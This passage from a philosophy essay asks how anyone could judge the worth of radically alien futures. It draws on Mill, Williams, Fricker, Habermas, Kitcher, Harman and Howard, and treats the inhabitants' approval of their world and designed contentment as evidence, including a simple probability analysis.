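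By this test, Taylor's listener is a good judge if she has come to love the raga and can still enjoy Bach. A convert who now finds Bach unbearable is a worse judge. MacIntyre's bilingual also passes if she still remembers her first language. Parents have an advantage over people who never had children, because they have lived both ways. But they knew childless life only when they were younger. Also, a mother who says she is glad she had children may mainly mean that she can't wish her daughter away, so her answer is better evidence that she loves her daughter than that parenthood is the better life.

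Experience can also make someone a worse judge. Suppose a young man is apprenticed to a bullfighter. Over ten years he learns to see differences in courage and grace that a tourist would miss, but he also stops noticing the bull's suffering. He understands the art better than the tourist, but he is worse at judging whether anyone should practise it.

Mill knew that some people who have enjoyed higher pleasures abandon them for lower ones. He answered that they had usually lost the capacity for the higher pleasures first. This is plausible for a poet who starts drinking heavily, but anyone can use the same answer to dismiss a judge they disagree with. The bullfighter and the tourist might each use it against the other, since he could claim that she has lost her capacity for tragedy and she could claim that he has lost his capacity for pity.

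We can sometimes check whether someone has lost a capacity without first deciding which pleasure is better. If a folk singer who has become an opera singer can still pick out the best performers at a folk festival, and other folk singers agree with her choices, she has probably kept her ear for folk music. If the apprentice winces at an injured dog but not at an injured bull, he has lost his pity only where it would interfere with his work, which is a good reason to distrust his judgment about bulls.

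Comparing people who learned two practices in opposite orders can also help show whether immersion produces their preferences. Suppose a hundred people grew up with opera and later learned gamelan music, while another hundred did the reverse. If eighty people in each group prefer gamelan, the order of learning can't explain their preference. If eighty in each group prefer whichever they learned second, immersion is probably producing the preference, and their judgments provide very little evidence about the music.

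### When nobody can join

If Taylor is right that a serious verdict on a culture requires study that changes the judge, nobody today can reach one about a world a million years away. Bernard Williams went further and thought such verdicts lose much of their point when the judge could not really adopt the other way of life. Taylor would presume that a culture has worth before studying it, but only if many different people have found meaning in it over a long time, and a future culture has no such record yet.

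People can still hold a conditional version of the presumption, that a future probably contains something admirable if it sustains many different beings for a very long time. A world that grew from ours over a million years could meet this condition. A population that a machine assembled an hour ago would be too recent, and a trillion copies of a single mind would lack the variety of temperaments that made the agreement impressive. Taylor was writing about humans, so extending his reasoning to other beings also requires assuming that what gives their lives meaning is the sort of thing humans could admire.

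Raz's thesis fares better, because it requires only the inhabitants, not the judge, to take part in their practices. If the inhabitants will be free to develop practices and will care about them, the thesis gives a judge today a reason to expect goods that she can't identify. But she can't use it to work out how much those goods will be worth.

Paul's warning about imagination applies even more strongly here, since a galaxy-being's experience may be unlike anything anyone has felt. Pettigrew's calculation can still be done, but with much less evidence for the probabilities. The woman deciding about a child could ask her sister. If nobody could tell her anything about parenthood, she might just as reasonably have given 90 a 30% chance and 10 a 40% chance, and trying would then have been worth only 44.8. Someone estimating the value of life among the galaxy-beings has nobody to ask, and small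 changes in her guesses can reverse the answer in the same way.

Mill's test needs judges who have known both lives, and there are none today. The closest candidate is Hänni's insider, the later version of today's viewer who helped develop the galaxy-beings' world throughout its history. She would have lived as a human and as a galaxy-being, and she might still be able to enjoy a human evening with friends. But everyone in her position would have been human first. Without anyone who had lived the two lives in the reverse order, she couldn't rule out that she prefers the later life because it came second.

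## Judging people one cannot meet or talk with

Mill's test relies on judges who have lived both lives being compared, and nobody has lived both a present-day life and one in the distant future. Some philosophers think even a judge with that experience might lack something she needs. Bernard Williams thought there was no point in praising or condemning a way of life that the judge's own people could not adopt. Jürgen Habermas and Philip Kitcher hold that people should settle moral questions by talking with everyone affected. Nobody today can join the inhabitants of the distant future or talk with them.

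### Real and notional confrontations

Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), rejects the relativist view that each society is right by its own standards and that outsiders should therefore not criticise it. If people who have never practised human sacrifice meet people who do, their horror need not come from a misunderstanding, because even if they don't know what the ritual means, they can see somebody deliberately killing a captive. Besides, "tolerate every society's morality" is itself a universal moral rule, which a relativist is not entitled to impose.

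Williams distinguishes two ways in which outlooks can conflict. A confrontation between two outlooks is *real* for a group of people if each outlook is a live option for them, meaning that they already hold it or could adopt it in their actual circumstances without losing their hold on reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale. A confrontation is *notional* if people know about both outlooks but could not live by at least one of them. His examples of ways of life that people today could not adopt are those of a Bronze Age chief and a medieval samurai. Enthusiasts could buy swords and study the samurai's code, but they would have no lord to serve and no society that took their rank for granted.

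Williams calls his view the *relativism of distance*. Words such as "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong", he argues, apply to a whole outlook only in real confrontations, so people should not make such judgements in notional ones.

An outlook can be open to judgment even if no one could now hold it. No chemist today could sincerely believe in phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought escaped from burning things, yet anyone can say that the phlogiston theory is false. Williams agrees, and in his earlier essay *The truth in relativism* he claims truth for relativism only in ethics. He thinks ethics isn't objective in the way science is, and someone who disagrees has little reason to accept the relativism of distance.

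Williams concludes only that justice may be an exception to his relativism. The people of a medieval kingdom had some idea of justice, and modern ideas descend from it, though modern ideas of equal rights seem out of place there. One can also call a whole society unjust without finding anyone to blame. Critical theorists ask, for example, whether people accepted the story that justified their rulers' power only because the rulers had power. If so, the story is discredited ethically as well as intellectually.

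If most of the galaxy-beings served a small minority and said they were glad to, a viewer could ask the critical theorists' question about them too. The beings' idea of justice might also descend from the viewer's, because their world grew out of human life. The alien AIs in the other video would have no such link to her, even if they had developed their own idea of justice.

### A future that people help to make

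Williams says the future is the only purely notional confrontation in which people have some responsibility for the other side's values. People naturally try to pass on a good deal to their own children, but he thinks they shouldn't try to "seal" particular values into remote generations, even if new developments made this possible. To do so confidently, they would have to believe their values were objective, which he considers a mistake. He thinks they should instead leave resources for an adequate life, what they take to be their knowledge, and the practice of free inquiry. He admits that this legacy isn't neutral, because free inquiry rules out some ways of life, possibly including the ones most worth living.

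This advice is hard to reconcile with refusing to judge future outlooks. Suppose people can choose between a future whose inhabitants will question their customs and one whose inhabitants never will. Williams would have them aim for the first. He could say that he is only advising people today, not judging either society. But people who aim for a particular future presumably think it will be better, as a woman does if she refuses to sell her farm to a developer because she wants hedgerows there after her death.

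His argument for restraint also has a gap. Earlier in the same chapter, he says that people can deny that ethics is objective and still make ethical claims about the whole world. Someone who hates torture, but thinks this hatred has no objective basis, can consistently want nobody to be tortured ten thousand years from now and try to bring that about. A better reason for restraint is that people's values may be mistaken or incomplete. Many Europeans in 1500, for example, would have made the burning of heretics permanent if they could. Moral realists can accept this reason too, and they have even more cause to worry about getting the answer wrong.

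The confrontation with the galaxy-beings may also change from notional to real. Williams says that whether an outlook is a real option depends partly on whether people's situation could change. Nobody alive could adopt the galaxy-beings' outlook next year, but if people could live for a million years and keep growing, it might eventually become a real option for them, and by Williams's test they could then judge it. In that case, his view gives today's viewer a reason to wait before judging, but not to conclude that there will never be anything to judge.

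### Does it matter whether one could convert?

Fricker (2010), in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance*, argues that Williams misclassifies some notional confrontations as real. Williams says that all confrontations between living cultures are now real. But a group of Western liberals could not sincerely adopt the moral outlook of a Yemeni village and live by it at home. Fricker says the attempt would be "Reality TV minus the TV". By Williams's test this confrontation is notional, although he wanted to allow people to judge other living cultures.

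The test also excludes too much of the past from judgment. Hardly anyone in Fricker's society could sincerely deny women the vote or feel ashamed of showing an ankle, so the Victorians' outlook isn't a real option there. Yet Williams never claimed that the Victorians were beyond criticism.

Fricker then asks why the possibility of conversion should matter. A judge needs to understand what people were doing and what it meant to them, but Fricker sees no reason for her to withhold judgment once she does. Fricker calls the exception for justice "the thin end of the wedge". If people may call an ancient society unjust because their idea of justice descends from earlier ones, they can presumably call it cruel on the same grounds.

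Gray (2024), in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, defends Williams with a new interpretation of what he meant by an "outlook" and argues that Fricker's criticisms can be overcome. Even with a better way to separate the outlooks we can judge from those too distant to judge, we would still need a reason to separate them.

Fricker suspects Williams was partly worried about blame. She imagines a schoolmaster of a few decades ago who regularly caned boys, took no pleasure in it, and believed, like nearly everyone around him, that it was good discipline. She thinks the caning was bad, but that people now shouldn't blame him, because he was in no position to see what was wrong with it. They can instead feel what she calls "moral-epistemic disappointment".

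Separating blame from other criticism makes it much easier to judge the future. A viewer who calls the galaxy-beings' world poor isn't blaming them, since they don't exist yet. Fricker also finds in Williams's early essay the idea that appraisal gets its point from its relation to people's concerns, and she takes these to be mainly practical, such as what to do about another society. If practical concerns give appraisal its point, judging the distant future has more point than judging the distant past, because people have to decide which futures to make more likely but don't have to decide what to do about the samurai. This is a strong reason not to extend the relativism of distance to the future, and Williams's remark about responsibility supports it.

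### Testing a rule with the people it binds

Immanuel Kant's best-known moral test is whether a person could will that everyone act on her principle. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, points out that Kant addresses this test to a single "you", which makes it look as if each person could carry it out alone. Habermas thinks the test actually requires her to take up everyone else's perspective and ask whether all of them could will the norm, and that this requires a discussion in which everyone concerned takes part. Under his *discourse principle*, a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in such a discussion.

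Suppose some sighted architects write the rules for a block of flats where many blind people will live. They imagine being blind, and require handrails everywhere. Later they ask the residents, who want a hard floor in the lobby because they find their way by the echo of footsteps. The architects weren't selfish, and they sincerely tried to take up the residents' perspective. But they relied on their own idea of it, and thinking harder would probably not have corrected that idea.

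The word "could" in the discourse principle raises a difficulty. If a norm's validity depends on what people *could* accept under ideal conditions, someone who knew enough about everyone might work out alone which norms are valid, and actual discussion would only be a far more reliable way to find out. But if validity depended on what people *do* accept, one stubborn neighbour could veto a fair rule. Habermas needs both ideal discussion as the standard and real discussion as the way people try to meet it. On this reading, people today lack a reliable way to find out which norms the inhabitants of the distant future could accept, but there may still be an answer.

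Habermas also intends the principle for norms that claim to bind everyone. He treats questions about what makes a life good differently, because people answer them based on their own history and ideals. The principle therefore counts against a viewer who wants to lay down laws for the galaxy-beings without hearing from them, but it allows her to think that the mathematicians at the lit grid lead rather narrow lives. The objection that she can't judge people without talking to them is much stronger when she makes rules for them than when she forms an opinion of how they live.

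Choosing which future to bring about falls between these two activities. The choice affects the future's inhabitants more than almost any norm could, though it isn't a norm they must obey. Someone who accepts Habermas's reasons for consulting people has some reason to want the inhabitants to take part in the choice too.

### Kitcher's ideal conversation

In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher starts from history, mainly the end of slavery, the opening of more careers and roles to women, and the growing acceptance of same-sex couples. According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, he thinks that such changes were needlessly slow and unsteady and that a better method would have helped, although acceptance of same-sex couples came notably faster. He calls his method *democratic contractualism*.

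In Kitcher's method, people begin with a situation that somebody finds objectionable and ask whether they are justified in treating it as a problem. If they are, they look for a solution that everyone affected can live with. At both stages they try to come as close as they can to an ideal conversation, which includes the perspective of everyone affected, uses the best available information, and takes place among people who care about one another's aims. Kitcher says he differs from Kant, Rawls and Habermas in offering a method for real people to use. He also thinks moral progress consists in solving problems rather than discovering truths that were there all along.

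The history of slavery shows why including everyone matters. Slaveholders discussed slavery at length with one another, but they could have continued indefinitely without hearing the main objection to it. Frederick Douglass's 1845 autobiography gave readers an account of slavery by a man who had been enslaved.

In *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, Lalumera (2025) notes a tension between including everyone and requiring participants to be virtuous. A conversation open to everyone affected would include slaveholders who feel no sympathy for the people they own. If only sympathetic people may speak, somebody has to select them, and might turn away a woman who can't sympathise with the man who sold her children. The galaxy-beings would make this even harder, because a judge today wouldn't know what sympathy looks like in them.

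*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) considers whether a good method might itself constitute moral progress, as well as help bring it about. The answer matters greatly for judging a distant future. If a conversation among everyone affected is what makes a moral conclusion an improvement, then no conclusion people reach today about that future's inhabitants could qualify, however well informed. But if conversation is valuable because it reveals facts and complaints that people would otherwise miss, other ways of revealing them could partly replace it.

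The paper proposes that people could identify the ideal procedure by studying clear historical cases of moral progress. But if people can already tell that abolition was progress, they seem able to recognise progress without the procedure. A defender could compare the cases to samples of gold, which people could recognise long before chemists discovered what makes something gold. The comparison shows that the view isn't circular, but it gives no reason to think that progress consists in a procedure. Abolition seems to have been good mainly because people stopped owning other people, and it would have been good even if a king had ordered it without consulting anyone.

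### When the other side cannot answer

*Future Publics* (MacKenzie 2013) mentions the "political impotence" of people who don't yet exist, one reason scholars give for thinking democracies handle long-term problems badly. Decisions also change who will exist, as the non-identity problem shows. If settlers want to consult everyone affected before founding either future A or future B, they won't know whom to invite until they have decided.

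One possible substitute is a representative, such as Wales's Future Generations Commissioner. A representative can argue for clean rivers in 2100 with some authority, because people will need water whatever they come to believe. But she couldn't ask the galaxy-beings for instructions, and they couldn't dismiss her if she misrepresented them. She could represent their basic needs fairly well, though an outsider could list most of these without her, and she could say little about the art of timing moons.

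People could also imagine the dialogue, as in Gloor's hearing for possible people, where the judge makes up both sides' answers. Habermas would have reason to object, because the judge is then reasoning alone, as he complained Kant's thinker does. Imagined dialogue can still help a planner notice oversights. If she has to speak as a resident of 2150, she may realize that nobody has arranged to guard the nuclear waste, though she can't raise an objection that depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

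A third substitute is to keep decisions revisable. If a town decides not to flood a valley, its residents' grandchildren can still choose to flood it, whereas flooding it now would destroy its orchards for good. A long series of conversations between generations could then replace the impossible conversation with the distant future. Suppose a woman of eighty talks with her granddaughter of twenty, who at eighty talks with a granddaughter of her own. Each conversation would link people born sixty years apart, so about 17,000 of them would span a million years. The two people in each conversation could probably adopt one another's outlooks, so every confrontation would be real in Williams's terms.

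However, nobody in the series could compare the first generation with the last. A slow decline could go unnoticed if each generation found its parents' changes reasonable, just as the woman who joined a sect found each step reasonable. A good archive would help if later people could still understand it.

Even when a decision can be reversed, a later generation without the habit of arguing fairly will find it difficult to reverse it well. *Discursive Justice in and With Future Generations* suggests that people today may wrong later generations by making it harder for them to reason together justly, for example by creating a future in which political agents need more intellectual and moral virtue than they do now. This fits well with Williams's advice to pass on free inquiry.

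Some choices can't be kept open. For example, if alien AIs replace everything remotely human, no human will be left to reconsider. Someone who wants later people to decide therefore has a reason to avoid this future even before judging what it would contain. That reason is weaker if the AIs could reconsider for themselves, since the original demand was to hear from everyone affected, human or not.

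### Valuing together

In *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures*, Hänni isn't troubled that other people would have shaped the insider's judgement, because ordinary valuing is "already done together to a significant extent". He adds in a footnote that, for almost everyone, the process that determines a person's actions already involves other people, and that some of this involvement can't easily be dismissed as unrelated to ethics. He thinks "we probably should grow up together".

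People surely do influence one another's values. A man may believe that he decided on his own to become a nurse, and forget the aunt who took him round her ward and the friend who talked him out of law school. But this doesn't show that people should influence one another's values. A friend and an advertiser can both change what a woman wants. The friend gives her reasons, which she can check and reject, while the advertiser's jingle may work best if she never thinks about it.

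Williams gives a more extreme example, in which Martians threaten to destroy the Earth unless humans agree on a certain form of ethical life, and within a couple of generations they agree. The threat explains their agreement, so the agreement is no evidence that this way of life is good. If they could later live that way stably and reflectively without the threat, that would be some evidence for it. Williams says uncoerced agreement would have to grow "from inside human life", which requires free institutions and some variety in how people live.

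Hänni uses the same phrase to describe how he hopes the future will develop. He contrasts this with making an artificial system that is more capable than humanity and fairly separate from it, and that would "design human affairs from the outside". But an influence that comes from inside human life isn't necessarily good, as the examples of the sect's recruiters and the people who taught the bullfighter's apprentice to ignore the bull show.

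Hänni's remark gives joint reflection some support because it undermines the idea that people find out what they really value by thinking alone, and that company only distorts the result. The solitary thinker learned her language and most of her standards from other people. Cutting her off from everyone for a million years would be a drastic intervention, so its results need as much defence as those of a million years of conversation. A defender of solitary reflection can still say that the thinker sometimes needs to get away from other people's opinions, but a short time alone would be enough for that.

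Some things people value are shared projects. Two sisters who run a bakery can't settle what they jointly want it to become by thinking separately and then comparing their conclusions, because each sister's answer depends partly on what the other would enjoy and is willing to do. If the future of humanity is a project like this, people have a reason to work out together what they want from it, even if each of them could reflect well alone. This reason applies to those who will share the project, but it doesn't give an outsider grounds for trusting whatever they conclude.

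Hänni predicts that a dozen solitary versions of one person would disagree, and growing up in a group instead does not remove that disagreement. If a thousand people reflected together in each of the twelve cases, the members of each group would probably come to understand one another very well. But the twelve groups might still find one another silly unless they had also been talking to each other.

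## What the inhabitants' approval of their world shows

Each of the twelve groups would probably be fond of the world it had made. Suppose a viewer today could ask the inhabitants of such a world one question, and they answered that their world was wonderful and they wouldn't change it.

How much the inhabitants' approval shows depends partly on what makes a life go well. If a life goes well when people get what they want, sincere approval comes close to proving that the lives of those who answered are good. If achievement matters too, their approval proves much less, since the astrologers at the lit grid would also have strongly approved.

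### Being glad afterwards

People often decide what to do by asking whether they will be glad they did it. Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing one evening between working on a paper and going to a film. She saw that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can reason in the same way, because she will love the child and won't wish she had waited. Yet she should wait, so her reasoning must be mistaken.

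The later gladness can be reasonable even if it doesn't justify the earlier choice. Harman sets aside cases where the gladness is unreasonable or rests on misleading evidence, such as a drug that makes people happy with terrible choices. At thirty, the mother may admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited and had a different child. She still prefers that her son exists, because she loves him, and Harman finds this entirely reasonable. But at fourteen she doesn't love him yet, so she can't use that love as a reason to have him.

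Harman traces the error to a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you will be no worse at knowing or evaluating things by then, you should have that preference now. The matching principle for beliefs is more plausible. Beliefs should match the truth, which stays the same, so a later self who knows at least as much as you do is like an expert. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change even if you learn nothing, because you come to love different people and your character changes.

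Harman's example of joining the army reserves in peacetime is the closest to the case of the galaxy-beings. A man who doesn't mind being lazy and likes to challenge authority foresees that the army would make him tough and respectful, and that he would come to value these traits. She thinks this gives him no good reason to enlist.

Her most disputed example is a deaf baby called Stevie, whose parents must decide whether to give him a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the auditory nerve. If they decline, deafness will shape his friendships and character, and he and his parents will later be glad of the choice. Harman still thinks they should choose the implant, because she believes that the distinctive goods of deafness don't outweigh the ways it limits a life. Many Deaf people reject that belief. Her argument against the principle doesn't depend on that belief, since the case of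 the fourteen-year-old is enough.

The girl would also be glad if she waited, because she would love the child she had later. Harman thinks having a baby at fourteen would still be a bad choice, so being glad either way doesn't mean she can't go wrong. Comparing how glad she would be in each case doesn't show which choice is better either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, but she would be passionately glad if she had the child and only mildly glad if she was prudent and didn't.

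The inhabitants of a distant future would be in the mother's position, because they would love one another and hardly any of them would exist if history had gone differently. The people of either future, A or B, would be glad that theirs came about, so their approval gives very little help to settlers who must choose between the two.

The mother who is glad she had her son can still tell another fourteen-year-old to wait. So the viewer should instead ask the inhabitants whether people starting from the beginning, with nobody there to love yet, ought to take the same course. The inhabitants' answer would be a belief about which course is better, so Harman's objection to deferring to later preferences wouldn't apply, though love can bias beliefs too.

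### Pasts that people cannot regret

People who are glad about a life also tend to affirm whatever made it possible. R. Jay Wallace calls this the *affirmation dynamic* in his book *The View from Here*. In his summary of the book, *Précis of The View from Here* (2016), he explains that a young mother who is deeply attached to her child is committed to affirming her decision to conceive, because the child wouldn't exist without it. He insists that her inability to regret the decision doesn't justify it.

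Bernard Williams discussed a painter, loosely modelled on Gauguin, who abandons his family for the South Seas and does great work there. Williams thought that success could justify the desertion retroactively, at least for the painter. Wallace, by contrast, thinks the painter should be deeply ambivalent, because the people he wronged still have a claim against him. Thomas Nagel, reviewing *The View from Here* in the London Review of Books (2014), gives a case that favours Wallace. A friend breaks his promise to drive you to the airport, and the plane you miss crashes with no survivors. You can't regret that he broke his promise, but he still shouldn't have done it.

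Wallace holds that if someone's ancestors met in a refugee camp because of a pointless war, loving that person commits you to affirming the war. Nagel finds this extravagant and proposes a "statute of limitations" on how far back affirmation reaches. He thinks people can take the distant past as given and reserve their gladness and regret for what came after it.

Suppose the galaxy-beings' world began with a massacre, and none of them would exist without it. If Wallace is right, they might sincerely tell the viewer that they wouldn't change anything, even the massacre. If Nagel is right, they can love their lives and still deplore how their world began. Their love for their lives doesn't show, on either view, that anyone should have carried out the massacre, and people today should still prevent it.

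### Sour grapes

In *Transforming Others*, Dana Howard (2015) retells a supposedly true story about an old clown from the Fratellini family. He said on French television that when he was a child his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. The clown seemed grateful, but hardly anyone will think his gratitude excuses his father.

The political theorist Jon Elster's idea of *adaptive preferences* offers one explanation for the inhabitants' approval. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that for Elster this happens unconsciously, in response to the pain of wanting what one can't have. His idea describes only how a preference forms and involves no objective standard of wellbeing. The grapes might be sour, but the fox's opinion is no evidence of it, because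 he would have thought the same of sweet ones.

Howard uses this to criticise the clown's father without claiming that a comic walk is worse than an ordinary one. Even a father who thinks clowning is the best profession must admit that breaking the boy's legs closes off most other lives. He therefore can't tell in advance whether his son's gladness will be a response to the joys of clowning or a way of coping with having nothing else.

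The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry about a different sort of adaptation, in which people in poor circumstances learn to ask for little. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, an article about young people who had rejected higher education, contrasts this self-abnegation with Elster's sour grapes. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum describes Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but that women had to put up with it. She later left, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police.

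Vasanti never *approved* of the abuse. Asked whether she accepted her marriage, she might have said yes, but she would also have said that it hurt. She lacked the idea that she had rights and that her husband was violating them. The viewer should therefore be wary of one sweeping answer from the galaxy-beings, and would learn more by asking what hurts, who does the unpleasant work, and whether anyone has tried to stop doing it.

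### The risk of dismissing what people say

An outsider who knows that people adapt to their circumstances can use this to explain away any answer she dislikes. A hearing doctor might assume that every Deaf patient who is glad to be deaf has just made the best of a misfortune. Nothing they could say would then count against his view. He has also spent his life adapting to hearing, but he doesn't discount his own preference for that reason.

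Howard, drawing on work by Elizabeth Barnes, argues that Stevie's mother may reasonably refuse to see her Deaf friends' gladness as mere coping. Deafness brings hardships, though many come from how other people treat deaf people, and Howard thinks a child who grows up signing can still pursue the same variety of worthwhile lives. She contrasts this with the case of the clown, whose father broke his legs to narrow his options.

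One also cannot dismiss a value just because somebody else caused it. John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist whose treatment makes a patient replace one philosophical belief with another and later approve of the treatment. Rawls thought her later approval irrelevant to whether the psychiatrist had acted rightly. Howard replies that its relevance depends on how the treatment worked. If the treatment simply implanted the approval, the approval counts for little. But if the patient has developed values that she can defend independently, they aren't discredited because the treatment led to them. Similarly, a person's love of music isn't discredited because it came from piano lessons her parents forced on her.

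*Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* points out a problem with correcting for adaptation by counting only desires that meet stricter conditions. The stricter the conditions, the more readily the theory lets officials override what people actually want. This danger is much smaller when an outsider only wants to know how good a life is. The viewer can doubt the galaxy-beings' praise for their world without claiming any right to rearrange it.

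### Approval by design

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the state grows people in bottles, sorts them into castes and plays recordings to them as they sleep to make each caste content with its place. When Lenina Crowne says she is glad not to be an Epsilon, the lowest caste, her companion answers that if she were one, her conditioning would have made her just as thankful not to be a Beta or an Alpha. The castes' approval of their own positions therefore can't show which position is best.

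The inhabitants' approval is still good evidence that they are content. A hedonist who trusts it may conclude that Huxley's world is rather good. Readers who recoil from that world usually think its people lack something else, such as freedom, serious art or lasting love. The inhabitants' approval is no evidence about those goods, because the state has trained them not to miss them.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a purer case. People may become able to design digital minds that never complain, and that willingly accept and even enjoy kinds of servitude that might still be bad. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this because past moral progress owed much to mistreated groups who protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. Chickens can't do these things either, but a chicken in a crowded shed plausibly suffers, and an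 observer can look for signs of it. The digital servants would show no such signs, because they wouldn't be suffering.

If a designer makes a mind that loves servitude, the mind's approval doesn't show that its life is good. The designer could also have made it love freedom, or counting sand, so its love for servitude isn't a response to anything good about it. There may still be nothing wrong with such a life, and a defender could ask why a being that loves its work needs rescuing. People would have to settle whether the life is bad on other grounds, such as whether the mind could do anything else if it wished to, or whether its owners would treat it decently if it were less obliging.

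### Approval in numbers

Suppose the viewer first thinks that a world is as likely to be good as bad. She also expects the inhabitants to approve in 95% of good worlds and 90% of bad ones, because most beings grow fond of whatever they have. If she then learns that they approve, her probability that their world is good rises from 50% to 95/(95 + 90), or about 51%. If she had expected approval in only 20% of bad worlds, it would rise to 95/(95 + 20), or about 83%.

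Inhabitants of good worlds approve equally often in both cases, so the whole difference comes from how often inhabitants of bad worlds approve. Rare criticism is stronger evidence here than praise, just as the solitary thinker's rare approval was stronger evidence than her rejections. In the first case, inhabitants would disapprove in 5% of good worlds and 10% of bad ones, so their disapproval would raise the probability that the world is bad to 10/15, or about 67%.

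More approvals add evidence only if they are independent. If each inhabitant separately has a 95% chance of approving in a good world and a 90% chance in a bad one, fifty unanimous approvals would raise the probability that the world is good from 50% to about 94%. But if one designer or one set of sleep recordings gave all fifty their opinion, the other forty-nine approvals add nothing to the first, and neither would a trillion more from the same source.

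Even the possibility that inhabitants were designed to approve of their world weakens their approval as evidence that the world is good. Suppose that, in the favourable case, somebody built the inhabitants of half the bad worlds to approve whatever happened. Inhabitants would then approve in all of that half and in 20% of the other, or 60% of bad worlds overall. The probability that an approving world is good would fall from 83% to 95/(95 + 60), or about 61%.

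Approval is therefore informative if the inhabitants would have withheld it had things gone badly. Two further conditions help to show whether they would have. The first is that nobody designed the inhabitants to approve. A designer who wants contented servants has a reason to make their approval unconditional, though design does no harm if it makes approval depend on how things are going, as evolution did when it made burns hurt. The second, which Mill also required of his judges, is that the inhabitants know the alternatives. The viewer has some evidence that their praise isn't automatic if some of them have lived elsewhere and chosen to return, or if they praise their schools but complain bitterly about their courts.

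Howard reaches a related conclusion about parents. A child's predicted gladness about one choice is never enough to justify that choice, and parents must also ask how the child would feel about the alternative. The clown's son would have been glad to keep his legs whole, and nobody would suspect that this gladness was a way to cope, so the comparison favours leaving his legs alone. Stevie would reasonably be glad of either choice, so his parents have to decide on other grounds. Howard warns against inferring that both options are equally good.

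Someone today can only predict whether the inhabitants of a distant future would approve of their world. If she is already certain that they would approve whether their world was good or bad, imagining their approval should not change her judgment of that world.

### Taking someone's word about value

Suppose the approval passes these tests. The viewer would readily take a galaxy-being's word about the distance between two moons, but taking its word that timing their orbits is worth devoting a lifetime to seems different, and philosophers disagree about why.

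Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), imagines Eleanor, whose only reason for believing that eating meat is wrong is that a trustworthy friend told her so. Hills allows that Eleanor may *know* that it is wrong, but Eleanor doesn't understand why. She couldn't explain it to anyone else, or work out for herself whether eating oysters is wrong too. Hills thinks people have strong reason to seek this understanding and can't get it just by trusting someone.

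Sarah McGrath finds the oddness of moral deference especially puzzling for moral realists. If there are moral facts, some people presumably know them better than others, and deferring to those people should be as sensible as deferring to a chemist. She considers one possible explanation, that nobody can independently check a supposed moral expert's record. Anyone can check whether it rained when a forecaster predicted rain, but to check someone's moral record you have to rely on your own moral judgements.

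McGrath's difficulty is the more serious one for the viewer. Someone choosing between two futures mainly needs to get the ranking right, and could do that without fully understanding it. Howard makes a similar point about hearing parents, who can rely on what Deaf adults tell them about a deaf life without being able to imagine it. But those parents can meet many Deaf adults, ask follow-up questions and watch how their lives go. The viewer could at most check the galaxy-beings on questions where she is already confident, such as whether slavery is wrong. If they got these right, she would have some reason to trust them further, though they could still be wrong about moons.

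### Values people will hold later

If later people might know better, perhaps people today should try to predict later values and adopt them early. In *Axiological Futurism*, John Danaher proposes a systematic study of how human values could change. He separates the question of how they *will* change from how they *should*. He notes that current morality may be mistaken, so people might want to see where moral progress lies and "get ahead of the curve", as some American judges have tried to do in order to be on the right side of history. But someone convinced that present values are correct has just as much reason to study how they might change, so as to protect them.

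Danaher wants to map the range of values that future societies might hold, though he doesn't promise precise forecasts. He thinks much work on the risks of new technology assumes enormous technical change but almost no change in values. He also answers the objection that people can't imagine a moral outlook different from their own. He argues that historians of science can work out what it was like to believe in phlogiston without believing in it, and that a student of future values can likewise explore an outlook she doesn't share.

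A map of this kind doesn't show which places on it are worth going to. *Predicting what future people value*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes up Danaher's project. In the discussion, its author points to earlier work by Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom on how competition could select against compassionate values and favour those that help their holders win a race to colonise space. The winners would presumably approve of those values.

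MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the same doubt about the past. People today think that values have improved over the last few centuries, but they would probably think so wherever values had ended up, because the same history shaped the values they judge by. Liberal values may have spread because industrial societies that held them grew richer, or because trading partners had an incentive to conform. Neither process would reliably lead towards the truth, and either could stop if conditions changed. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, after intense pressure from the American government to end it. Somebody who had correctly predicted in 1880 that most Mormons would come to disapprove of polygamy would have learned about the federal government's power, but not about whether polygamy was wrong.

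A prediction that values will change gives people a reason to change their own only if it includes a good reason for the change. According to Forethought, humans slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. Suppose a forecaster is sure that people in 2200 will condemn this. If she expects this because they will have learned what chickens feel, people today should take the forecast seriously and look into what chickens feel. If she expects it only because some substitute will be cheaper than chicken, and people find it easy to condemn what they no longer want, the forecast gives people today no reason to change their values.

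## What idealised reflection is, and which version counts

Philosophers often ask what people would value if they had learned everything relevant, rather than forecasting what later people will value. A viewer might trust neither her first reaction to the galaxy-beings' world nor the beings' approval of it. She could then ask what she would think after *idealised reflection*, meaning thought with far more information, time and ability than she has. But philosophers have described several ideal thinkers, who might give her different answers.

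They also disagree about the role of the ideal thinker's verdict. A realist may treat it as evidence of what is valuable. *Idealising subjectivism* is the view that a thing is valuable relative to a person if, and because, an idealised version of her would value it. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *On the limits of idealized values* that the word "because" is essential. Without it, a realist could agree, since fully informed people's attitudes might match the truth about value without creating it.

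### Four ideal judges

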